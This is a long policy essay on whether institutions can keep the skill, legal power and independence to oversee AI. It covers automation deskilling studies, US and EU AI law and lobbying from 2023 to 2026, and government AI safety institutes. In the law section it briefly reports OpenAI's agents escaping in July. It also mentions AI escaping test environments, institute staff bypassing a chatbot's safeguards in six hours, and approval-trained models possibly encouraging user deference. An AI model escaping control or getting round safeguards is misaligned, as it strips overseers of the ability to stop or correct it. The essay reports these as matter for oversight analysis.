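Measured by money and staff, total regulatory capacity in the United States did not shrink between 1980 and 2019, but regulators' work grew faster. Outside homeland security and the patent office, staff rose by about 6% while the economy nearly tripled in size. NHTSA lost over two-fifths of its staff while the distance Americans drove more than doubled. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, cites an estimate that binding federal restrictions grew from roughly 400,000 in 1970 to over 1.1 million in 2024. That count is a rough measure of how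 much enforcement work agencies have, though each new restriction may also give an agency more authority.

A regulator's staff doesn't have to grow as fast as the economy. Computers let one inspector check more records, and flying became much safer while the FAA's regulatory staff shrank. But a regulator can't easily make up for a shortage of people who understand a new technology, and several of these agencies had probably fallen behind in that expertise.

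Regulators' staff numbers changed abruptly with elections and budgets, which counts against a simple story of gradual erosion. They rose by 19% from 1971 to 1972, when the government was building new safety and environmental agencies, and fell by 13% in the three years after 1980, as the Reagan administration took over and cut them. If growing industries had slowly weakened their regulators, staff numbers should have declined gradually. Industry lobbying may still have influenced the government's decisions, and it may help explain why car safety staffing never recovered.

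## What automation does to human skill

An institution that wants to restrict a technology, or just check it, needs people who can do the work without it. Suppose a tax office gives its inspectors an AI system that reads company accounts. An inspector with twenty years' experience may lose the skill of reading accounts unaided. A recruit who has only read the AI's summaries may never acquire it. An inspector who could still read the accounts may stop looking at them, so nobody notices when the AI misses a fraud.

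These losses happen at different speeds and need different remedies. The longest record of them comes from airline pilots, who now usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing.

### Pilots and the autopilot

In 1971 a team led by Mengelkoch trained pilots and tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still handle the controls, but their grasp of procedures and navigation had deteriorated badly. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. They tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator.

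The 16 pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. In one test, they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to steer. They made few serious errors, although only two of them ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacon, without the computer that normally follows the route. None had been practising this, and only one finished without a mistake. Four never set the final approach course printed on their charts, three descended below the minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They could still operate the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

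Casner and colleagues also switched off the cockpit's fault warnings and introduced faults. When a pilot's altimeter malfunctioned, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off at least four times.

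About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated, and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. This may be because they had stopped following the flight while the computer navigated, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for that. Nobody had tested these pilots before they used automation, and some may never have been good at diagnosing faults.

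*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about pilots' manual flying skills. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy much better than total flying hours or time since flight school. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation, which also reflects slight rustiness. Long-haul crews also make fewer landings, so the autopilot may not be the main cause of their rustiness.

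Pilots may not realise how much skill they have lost. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on all five manoeuvres fell below the standard for an American airline pilot's licence. A regulator could easily get the wrong answer if it asks its staff whether they can manage without AI.

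### How aviation regulators responded

An FAA team reported in 1996 that crews had trouble managing automated systems and keeping track of what their aircraft was doing. In January 2013 the FAA issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which told airlines that manual handling errors had increased and encouraged them to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The European regulator, EASA, followed in April with *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, whose recommendations were not mandatory. The FAA issued another alert in 2017, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency*, and later asked 324 respondents in its *SAFO Survey for Training* what airlines had done in response.

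The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) gives fuller guidance. It recommends that pilots sometimes fly whole departures and arrivals by hand. It also recommends testing them with unexpected problems, because well-rehearsed exercises may not reveal their real skill. It advises against monthly quotas of manual flying unless research supports them. These recommendations are not binding, but separate training rules require pilots to practise some manoeuvres by hand, including recovering from a stall and flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

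Many airlines still give pilots little chance to practise manual flying on real flights. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30% of which admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents wrote that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers on board, that pilots avoid it because monitoring software flags their deviations, and that the least experienced pilots practise least.

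On the four questions, regulators knew more in 2022 than in 1996. The FAA had legal authority throughout, but used it to require manual flying practice only in training. Its political independence is harder to judge. It based its 2022 guidance on recommendations from working groups that included the industry, yet it asked for more manual flying than many airlines allow. The substitute for an autopilot is a skilled pilot, and pilots' skills have become rustier. Some airspace procedures now need such precise flying that they require an autopilot, so even a perfectly skilled pilot could not replace it there.

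Flying became much safer over the same period, and the FAA partly credits automation. Lost skill does little harm while the machine works, so an institution can lose it for years without an accident revealing the loss.

### Doctors who had used AI for three months

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it with those they performed without AI in the three months after. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that doctors still did some examinations without AI after its introduction because the date of the examination determined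 whether they used it.

The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They did 795 without AI before it was introduced and 648 without it afterward, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, as HMP Global Learning Network reports, and a drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

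A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors might have influenced the result. In an interview carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk responded to similar doubts by saying that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors. That makes a problem at one hospital an unlikely explanation, but a change that affected all of them could still explain it.

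If AI was the cause, the doctors may have got used to it catching what they missed, and so looked less carefully on the days without it. Budzyń and Romańczyk themselves call it a change in behaviour. Doctors with that much experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Such a habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but it formed even though the doctors regularly worked without AI, so a rule that staff must work unaided on some days might not be enough.

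The result also shows how quickly a hospital could come to depend on AI. Many trials have found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas. But if the drop is real, a hospital that switched its AI off after three months would find fewer adenomas than it did before installing it.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues (2025), *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, suggests otherwise. It followed doctors at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half the examination rooms. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the results, calls them a "reassuring signal". With one observational study on each side, nobody can yet say whether AI usually makes doctors worse at working without it.

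### Learning with AI

Randomised trials give better evidence on whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about four points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%, and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

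The gap was widest on debugging, which is finding and explaining errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. This is worrying for the supervision of AI, because people need debugging skills to catch mistakes in code that AI has written.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found large differences within the AI group:

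| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
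| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked better questions. The trial also lasted about an hour and covered one library, which the participants didn't need to learn for their jobs. Shen and Tamkin expect today's coding agents to have a larger effect than the chat assistant they tested, because agents leave even less for the programmer to do.

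*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI, and then everyone did three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, against 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many. But the rules for excluding weak participants probably removed more of them from the group without AI. A second experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank: those who had used AI solved 71%, against 77% for the others, with no significant difference in skipping.

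Three in five AI users in the second experiment said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The people who asked for answers had missed the practice that the others got, and some may have been less willing to make an effort once they no longer had help. A quarter of an hour was too short for them to have forgotten how to do fractions.

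AI can also improve what people do without it. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews trials that found effects in both directions:

- About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics. Those with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than students who had practised without AI. Those whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss.
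- In a trial with 211 people, those with access to an AI assistant scored higher on a later test without it, by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain was still there a week later.
- In another with 968 people, participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by nearly a full standard deviation on most measures.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found a contrary result in a real workplace. Call-centre workers who had been using AI were still faster during its outages than before they got it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions.

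Fan thinks the effect on skill probably depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking, but stresses that no trial has randomised this directly. The experiments are also small, and the large datasets on AI use don't record what people can do without it. Fan therefore concludes that nobody knows whether AI is eroding skills across the population.

### Deferring to AI

People can also keep their skills but stop using their own judgement. *Who's in Charge?*, which has two authors at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's AI model Claude. In some, users asked Claude for permission to make everyday decisions. In others, they had it write the full text of romantic messages over 50 or more exchanges, and some users later regretted sending them.

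Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Among conversations that users gave feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who gave feedback. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more highly than average, so companies that train their models to win approval may unintentionally encourage deference.

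Such conversations were concentrated in personal matters such as relationships and health, so they offer little evidence of how an inspector would treat an AI's findings. *Who's in Charge?* also doesn't count every lost skill as a harm. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where he wants. Losing skills is more worrying for a regulator, which may have to judge, or switch off, the system that replaced them.

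### From people to institutions

The people in these studies were pilots, doctors, programmers, students, call-centre workers, online volunteers or chatbot users. None were inspectors, judges, auditors or AI safety researchers, whose skills matter most if an institution has to intervene. The nearest comparisons are the colonoscopies, which involve searching for a fault that is often absent, and the debugging questions, since safety researchers also have to find errors in code they didn't write. But a judge has weeks to think and hears from lawyers on both sides, so a judge should find it easier than a pilot to notice a machine's mistake.

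An institution can cope with a few people losing a skill if their colleagues still have it. AI makes this harder because everyone may adopt the same system in the same year. Managers may not notice the loss, because they see the work people do with AI. Fan describes an online learning platform where students' results fell in supervised tests and rose in unsupervised ones after ChatGPT appeared. An office that never tests its staff without AI has only the equivalent of the unsupervised scores. Airlines, by contrast, test their pilots in simulators.

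The slowest loss of skill begins when an institution stops training people. Junior staff often learn by handling simple cases, which are also the easiest to give to AI. Fan cites early evidence that companies adopting AI have hired fewer junior staff.

Take an imaginary regulator with 30 experts, one of each age from 35 to 64, who retire at 65. Training a new expert takes ten years. At the end of 2026 the regulator gives all its junior work to AI, and nobody else qualifies. The last expert retires 30 years later, but the regulator is in trouble long before that, especially if 5% of the remaining experts also leave for other jobs each year:

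| Years after training stops | Experts left, retirements only | Experts left if 5% a year also leave |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 23 |
| 10 | 20 | 12 |
| 18 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the institution needs 12 experts to investigate an AI company without relying on AI. It will have enough for 18 years if experts leave only by retiring, but for only ten if some also leave for other jobs. If it notices the problem in year ten and starts training people again, the first new experts will qualify in year 20, when only about four of the original ones are left.

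This regulator would still have most of its experts if superintelligence arrived at the end of 2029, but only four to ten if it arrived at the end of 2046. Even these numbers overstate its expertise if the experts have been leaving the work to AI. Mengelkoch's pilots lost much of their grasp of procedures in four months, so an expert who last ran an investigation unaided in 2030 may not be able to run one well in 2046.

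### Time and practice

A shorter timeline would not prevent most of the losses that researchers have measured. Skills that people already have can fade within months, and attention can lapse within a single flight, so both could happen well before 2029. Haslbeck and Hoermann's results suggest that skill depends mainly on recent practice, and the evidence does not show it falling steadily for as long as people use automation. An institution that kept practising might therefore keep its skills indefinitely. The seventeen years between 2029 and 2046 matter mostly because experts would retire and people who had never done the work unaided would take their place.

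To maintain pilots' manual flying skills, Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend extra manual training or moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flights. Navigation and fault-finding need more frequent practice, which Casner and colleagues think computer-based simulators could provide. The practice probably has to include unfamiliar problems. Pilots who said they sometimes trained with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the simulator than those who didn't, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Neither team retrained its pilots and retested them, so the evidence that practice restores these skills is indirect.

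Inattention may be the hardest effect of automation to correct. Casner and colleagues suggest having pilots monitor automation more actively, but doubt whether people can learn to concentrate on a system that seldom fails. A regulator could avoid relying on concentration by having inspectors reach their own conclusions before seeing the AI's. This would also give junior inspectors the practice they need, though it would use up much of the time AI is supposed to save.

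Staff under pressure would have a strong reason to skip the step they are meant to do without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin got a group that complied only after they changed their recruitment platform and recorded people's screens.

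## The contest over AI law, 2023 to 2026

Even an inspector who has kept all their skills needs a law to enforce. At the start of 2023, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law written for the most capable AI models. The four years since then are a short first test of Callander's race between what lawmakers learn and the political power the industry gains. If the industry is winning, laws should have become weaker as AI companies grew richer.

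| Year | AI law | Industry money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | OpenAI and Anthropic spend about $0.5 million on federal lobbying |
| 2024 | The AI Act enters into force; California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | The two companies spend about $2.5 million |
| 2025 | The US Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws; California enacts SB 53; the EU moves to delay part of its Act; President Trump issues an order against state AI laws; New York enacts a weakened RAISE Act | The first big AI election fund starts, and raises $125 million with its affiliates by December |
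| 2026 | Illinois enacts SB 315; Congress debates several federal bills and passes none | The two companies spend $5.75 million on lobbying in six months; AI election committees spend $79 million on races for Congress |

Both columns grew, so counting laws or dollars won't settle the matter. What the laws allow officials to do is more informative.

### Europe's law and its delays

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It also covers general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the rules for general-purpose models with voluntary codes, partly to protect young European AI companies, but negotiators kept the rules binding. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks,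 and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them or order a model off the market.

The high-risk rules have fared worse. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July 2025 dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. It explained that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready.

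Many of the companies that asked for the pause, including Airbus and BNP Paribas, mainly use AI rather than sell it. This is an early sign of the pattern Callander's account would predict, in which an industry's customers support it politically. However, the Commission's proposal left the rules for the most capable models largely unchanged, and those rules matter more for superintelligence.

### California, New York and Illinois

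California's legislature passed the strongest American AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

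Newsom then asked a group of experts what a better law would look like. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which drew on their report. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement, outside audits and ban on releasing dangerous models.

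New York followed a similar path in six months. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban on release and cut the maximum first fine to $1 million. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum first fine is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers, who will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours once the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

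Illinois partly reversed this pattern. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

### Washington and the states

The industry's main aim in Washington has been *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and offered no federal safety rules in exchange. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban in July.

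In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws his administration considered burdensome. The department created the task force in January 2026. But overturning a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not an executive order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, Illinois passed a stricter law the next summer, and California's SB 53 is still in force. The order may have discouraged legislators in other states from proposing AI laws, but that would be hard to detect.

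Members of Congress have since offered more in return for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, the leading developers would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it. One safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call.

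A Senate draft in September went further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. It would also let the federal government block the release of unsafe models, while still overriding state laws.

Over 16 months, proposals to preempt state AI laws went from offering nothing in return to requiring audits, and then to creating a power over releases that no American regulator has ever had. This is probably the best evidence that lawmakers were gaining ground, but these were only drafts. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers that month, some meant to help the industry grow, and by early December Congress had passed no general law on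 AI safety. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the Congress elected in November could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, though not an end to the patchwork of state laws.

### Lobbyists and election committees

OpenAI and Anthropic spent little on lobbyists until recently. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Their combined total was about ten times what they spent in all of 2023. But Google spent around $6.5 million and Microsoft around $5 million, both much the same as in earlier years, so the four companies' combined spending rose by only about a quarter. Spending rose again in the third quarter (POGO, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending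 on Lobbyists*), and Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

Election money grew much faster. Most of it went through *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The AI money came mainly from two networks that want different laws.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife, Anna. By April 2026 it and its affiliates had raised over $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The election filings compiled in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* show only $80.8 million raised and $37.6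 million spent, in 50 races. The network's own totals include money raised by nonprofit groups that don't have to name their donors.

Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic is its largest known backer. Its nonprofit parent had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Filings show that by December 1 its Democratic arm had spent $18.5 million on races (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*) and its Republican arm $7.9 million (Transformer, *Defending Our Values PAC*). Anthropic stipulated that the money it gave the nonprofit could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), but Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million of his own to the network.

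Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs, including smaller committees, spent a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. A committee backed by Meta also put more than $1.2 million into Texas primaries for state offices, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

### Who won in the midterms

Leading the Future backed three Republicans in the first House primaries in March, and all three won. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described them all as nearly certain to reach Congress, but one, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina, lost in November.

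About a third of the $79 million went on a single Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Three committees that favour safeguards spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Bores came a close second in June. The winner, Micah Lasher, is also a critic of the industry, having co-sponsored the same Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. A lawyer for Encode AI, which campaigns for safeguards, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him.

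After that race the AI committees mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. These are some of the November results, mostly from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, about $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
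| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, $612,000 against her later | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, about $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

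The committees also backed many candidates in safe seats, whose wins are poor evidence of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains this tactic using Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were already the favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Two years after the election spending that Callander cited, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won.

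These defeats don't prove that voters punished AI money. Democrats won control of Congress, so most Republicans in close races would have lost no matter who paid for their advertisements. Republicans backed by Public First lost some of those races too. Counting wins also misses the influence of money on politicians who are never targeted. White thinks much of Fairshake's leverage came from lawmakers' fear of it, and that they now have less to fear. The same is probably true of Leading the Future for now, but it still has just over $20 million, and its donors can easily afford to give more.

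### Public opinion and organised opposition

The preparation camp expects public concern to grow as people see more of what AI does. Pew Research Center surveys support this only in part. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. It then stayed at about half until 2025, although AI improved enormously in those two years. Support for regulation was already high, with 80% of Americans in a 2025 Gallup survey wanting the government to keep rules for AI safety even if development slowed down.

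In 2026 the opposition became organised, mostly around data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In March Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop construction of new AI data centres until the country has strong national safeguards. Congress hasn't passed it, but according to Stan, local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped to shape several important races. South Carolina's Annie Andrews, for instance, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". People inside the industry also expressed opposition, in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

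Many of these voters were worried about things other than superintelligence. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) lists jobs and energy bills among the main concerns, alongside AI's wider effects on society. A county that keeps out a data centre protects its own electricity supply, but the company may build in another state. If companies paid for their own power stations, some of the opposition might disappear, but the danger from AI would stay the same. A national moratorium, by contrast, would limit the computing power available for developing more capable models.

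Still, local anger can be useful to a legislator who cares about catastrophic risk. Of the things Callander says make an interest group powerful, AI companies have money, but they have few employees and an unpopular message. The opponents of data centres are numerous in many districts. Public support of this kind helped Congress regulate cars in 1966, when carmakers were far more popular than AI companies are now.

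### Did lawmakers lose ground?

Lawmakers gained in absolute terms, going from no law for the most capable models in 2023 to laws in the EU and three American states by the end of 2026. The timing also fits poorly with a simple account in which industry money defeated regulation. The industry's most important victory, the veto of SB 1047, came in 2024, when it had no AI super PAC and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $2.5 million on federal lobbying. Since then, its spending has multiplied and the laws have become somewhat stronger. But AI companies can also have influence without political spending. They were already important to California's economy, which could matter to a governor regardless of campaign donations.

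The laws have probably fallen behind what AI can do, since METR's time horizon grew from under an hour to about a working week in less than two years. When OpenAI's agents escaped in July, SB 53 was in force but gave California no power to stop the company's training, which paused only because OpenAI chose to pause it. OpenAI may not even have had to report the escape, because the law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that injure or kill someone. In 2024, having no power to block models did little harm, because the models of that time could hardly act on their own.

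The delays built into the laws make this worse. Illinois's first audits are due about 18 months after the governor signed the law. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow roughly thirtyfold in that time.

But this is a different failure from the defeat Callander fears. Lawmakers made slow progress in these years while AI advanced quickly, and slower AI development would have helped them. The evidence from this period therefore supports a longer timeline more than it justifies fearing one, provided the extra years come from slower development.

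Lawmakers knew more in 2026 than in 2023, thanks to expert advice, published safety frameworks and several alarming incidents. Their legal authority grew from almost nothing to a power to demand reports and, soon, audits, but only the EU can order a model off the market. Their political independence is harder to judge. Newsom and Hochul both weakened bills that the industry disliked, and the September draft shows that some senators were ready to go further than either governor. AI companies are also on both sides of the debate over regulation. This is close to Callander's proposal to make rival firms lobby against each other, but the best-funded campaign for regulation depends on a company that the rules would cover. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that critics suspect Anthropic of favouring rules that would benefit its own business.

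If a regulator blocks a new model, customers can still use the old one, just as drivers kept their existing cars after 1966. The old model is a tolerable substitute, and it may remain one for longer than the entrenchment argument implies. Dependence on AI makes it hard to switch off existing models, but much less hard to refuse new ones. The main drawback of refusal is commercial and military, because rivals abroad may go ahead with new models anyway.

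### What 2027 and later years could show

Callander's reading and the preparation camp's reading lead to different predictions about the new Congress. If Congress passes a law that overrides the states and contains only reporting duties, the industry will have regained much of what it lost in 2025 and 2026. If Congress instead keeps the power to block releases in the law, lawmakers will have caught up with what California's legislature wanted in 2024. The September draft came after OpenAI's agents escaped, so the accident may have contributed more to it than the passing of time. Laws that became stronger during a year without such an accident would be better evidence that time itself helps.

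Enforcement will be as informative as new legislation. New York can start enforcing its law in January 2027, and one early test is whether it ever fines a large developer. Other tests are whether Illinois's audits begin on schedule in 2028 and whether the EU applies its high-risk rules in December 2027 or postpones them again. A second postponement would be hard to blame on unfinished standards.

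The most revealing evidence about Callander's prediction would be who opposes AI safety laws. So far most of the opposition in the United States has come from AI developers and their investors. If hospitals, banks and small businesses start telling legislators in 2028 or 2030 that they can't operate under a proposed restriction, AI companies will have the broad support they now lack, and his prediction will look much stronger. If those customers stay neutral, or ask for stricter rules because unreliable AI costs them money, the industry's growth will have done less political damage than he fears.

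Researchers could also measure the lag between when a model first shows a dangerous ability, such as escaping a test environment, and when a regulator first gains the power to act on it. If the lag grew from one ability to the next while AI progress slowed, that would point to erosion. If it grew only because AI progress sped up, lawmakers would have fallen further behind without becoming weaker.

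## Governments' AI expertise and their reliance on AI companies

A government can use its powers against a dangerous model only if it knows the model is dangerous. At the start of 2023, hardly any officials could have tested an advanced AI model, so governments mostly had to rely on what developers told them. Britain, the United States and the European Union have since created public bodies to study these models. Over the same period, their armies and ministries have begun buying AI from the companies those bodies examine.

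### Three new public bodies

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces what is now the UK's AI Security Institute to a 2023 meeting between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even the company heads. He announced the institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. The EU's AI Office followed in 2024.

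| | Early resources | Latest resources | Power over companies | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 30 technical staff | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | None | Before release, if the company agrees |
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million in 2024 | About $10 million in 2026 | None | Before release, if the company agrees |
| EU AI Office | Plan for 140 staff in 2024 | Over 125 staff in a 2025 count | Fines and withdrawal from the market since August 2026 | Can demand access to models on the EU market |

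The British staff figures come from the AI Security Institute itself. Its technical staff has roughly tripled since the institute's early count, and in October the government promised it another £120 million, nearly two years' funding at the current rate. Anthropic, meanwhile, went from a value of about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion this May. Valuations measure investors' hopes, so cash is a fairer comparison. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion in one funding round, about 340 times the British institute's annual budget. Its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

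The institute also has trouble competing for staff. Apart from senior leaders, employees can earn at most £145,000 a year, and many turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies to work there. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* identifies rigid promotion rules and slow security clearances as further obstacles. Experts who haven't lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified meetings.

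Even so, the institute, with about a hundred specialists, has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later. Finding a flaw takes far fewer people than building a model, so the gap in capacity is smaller than the gap in money suggests.

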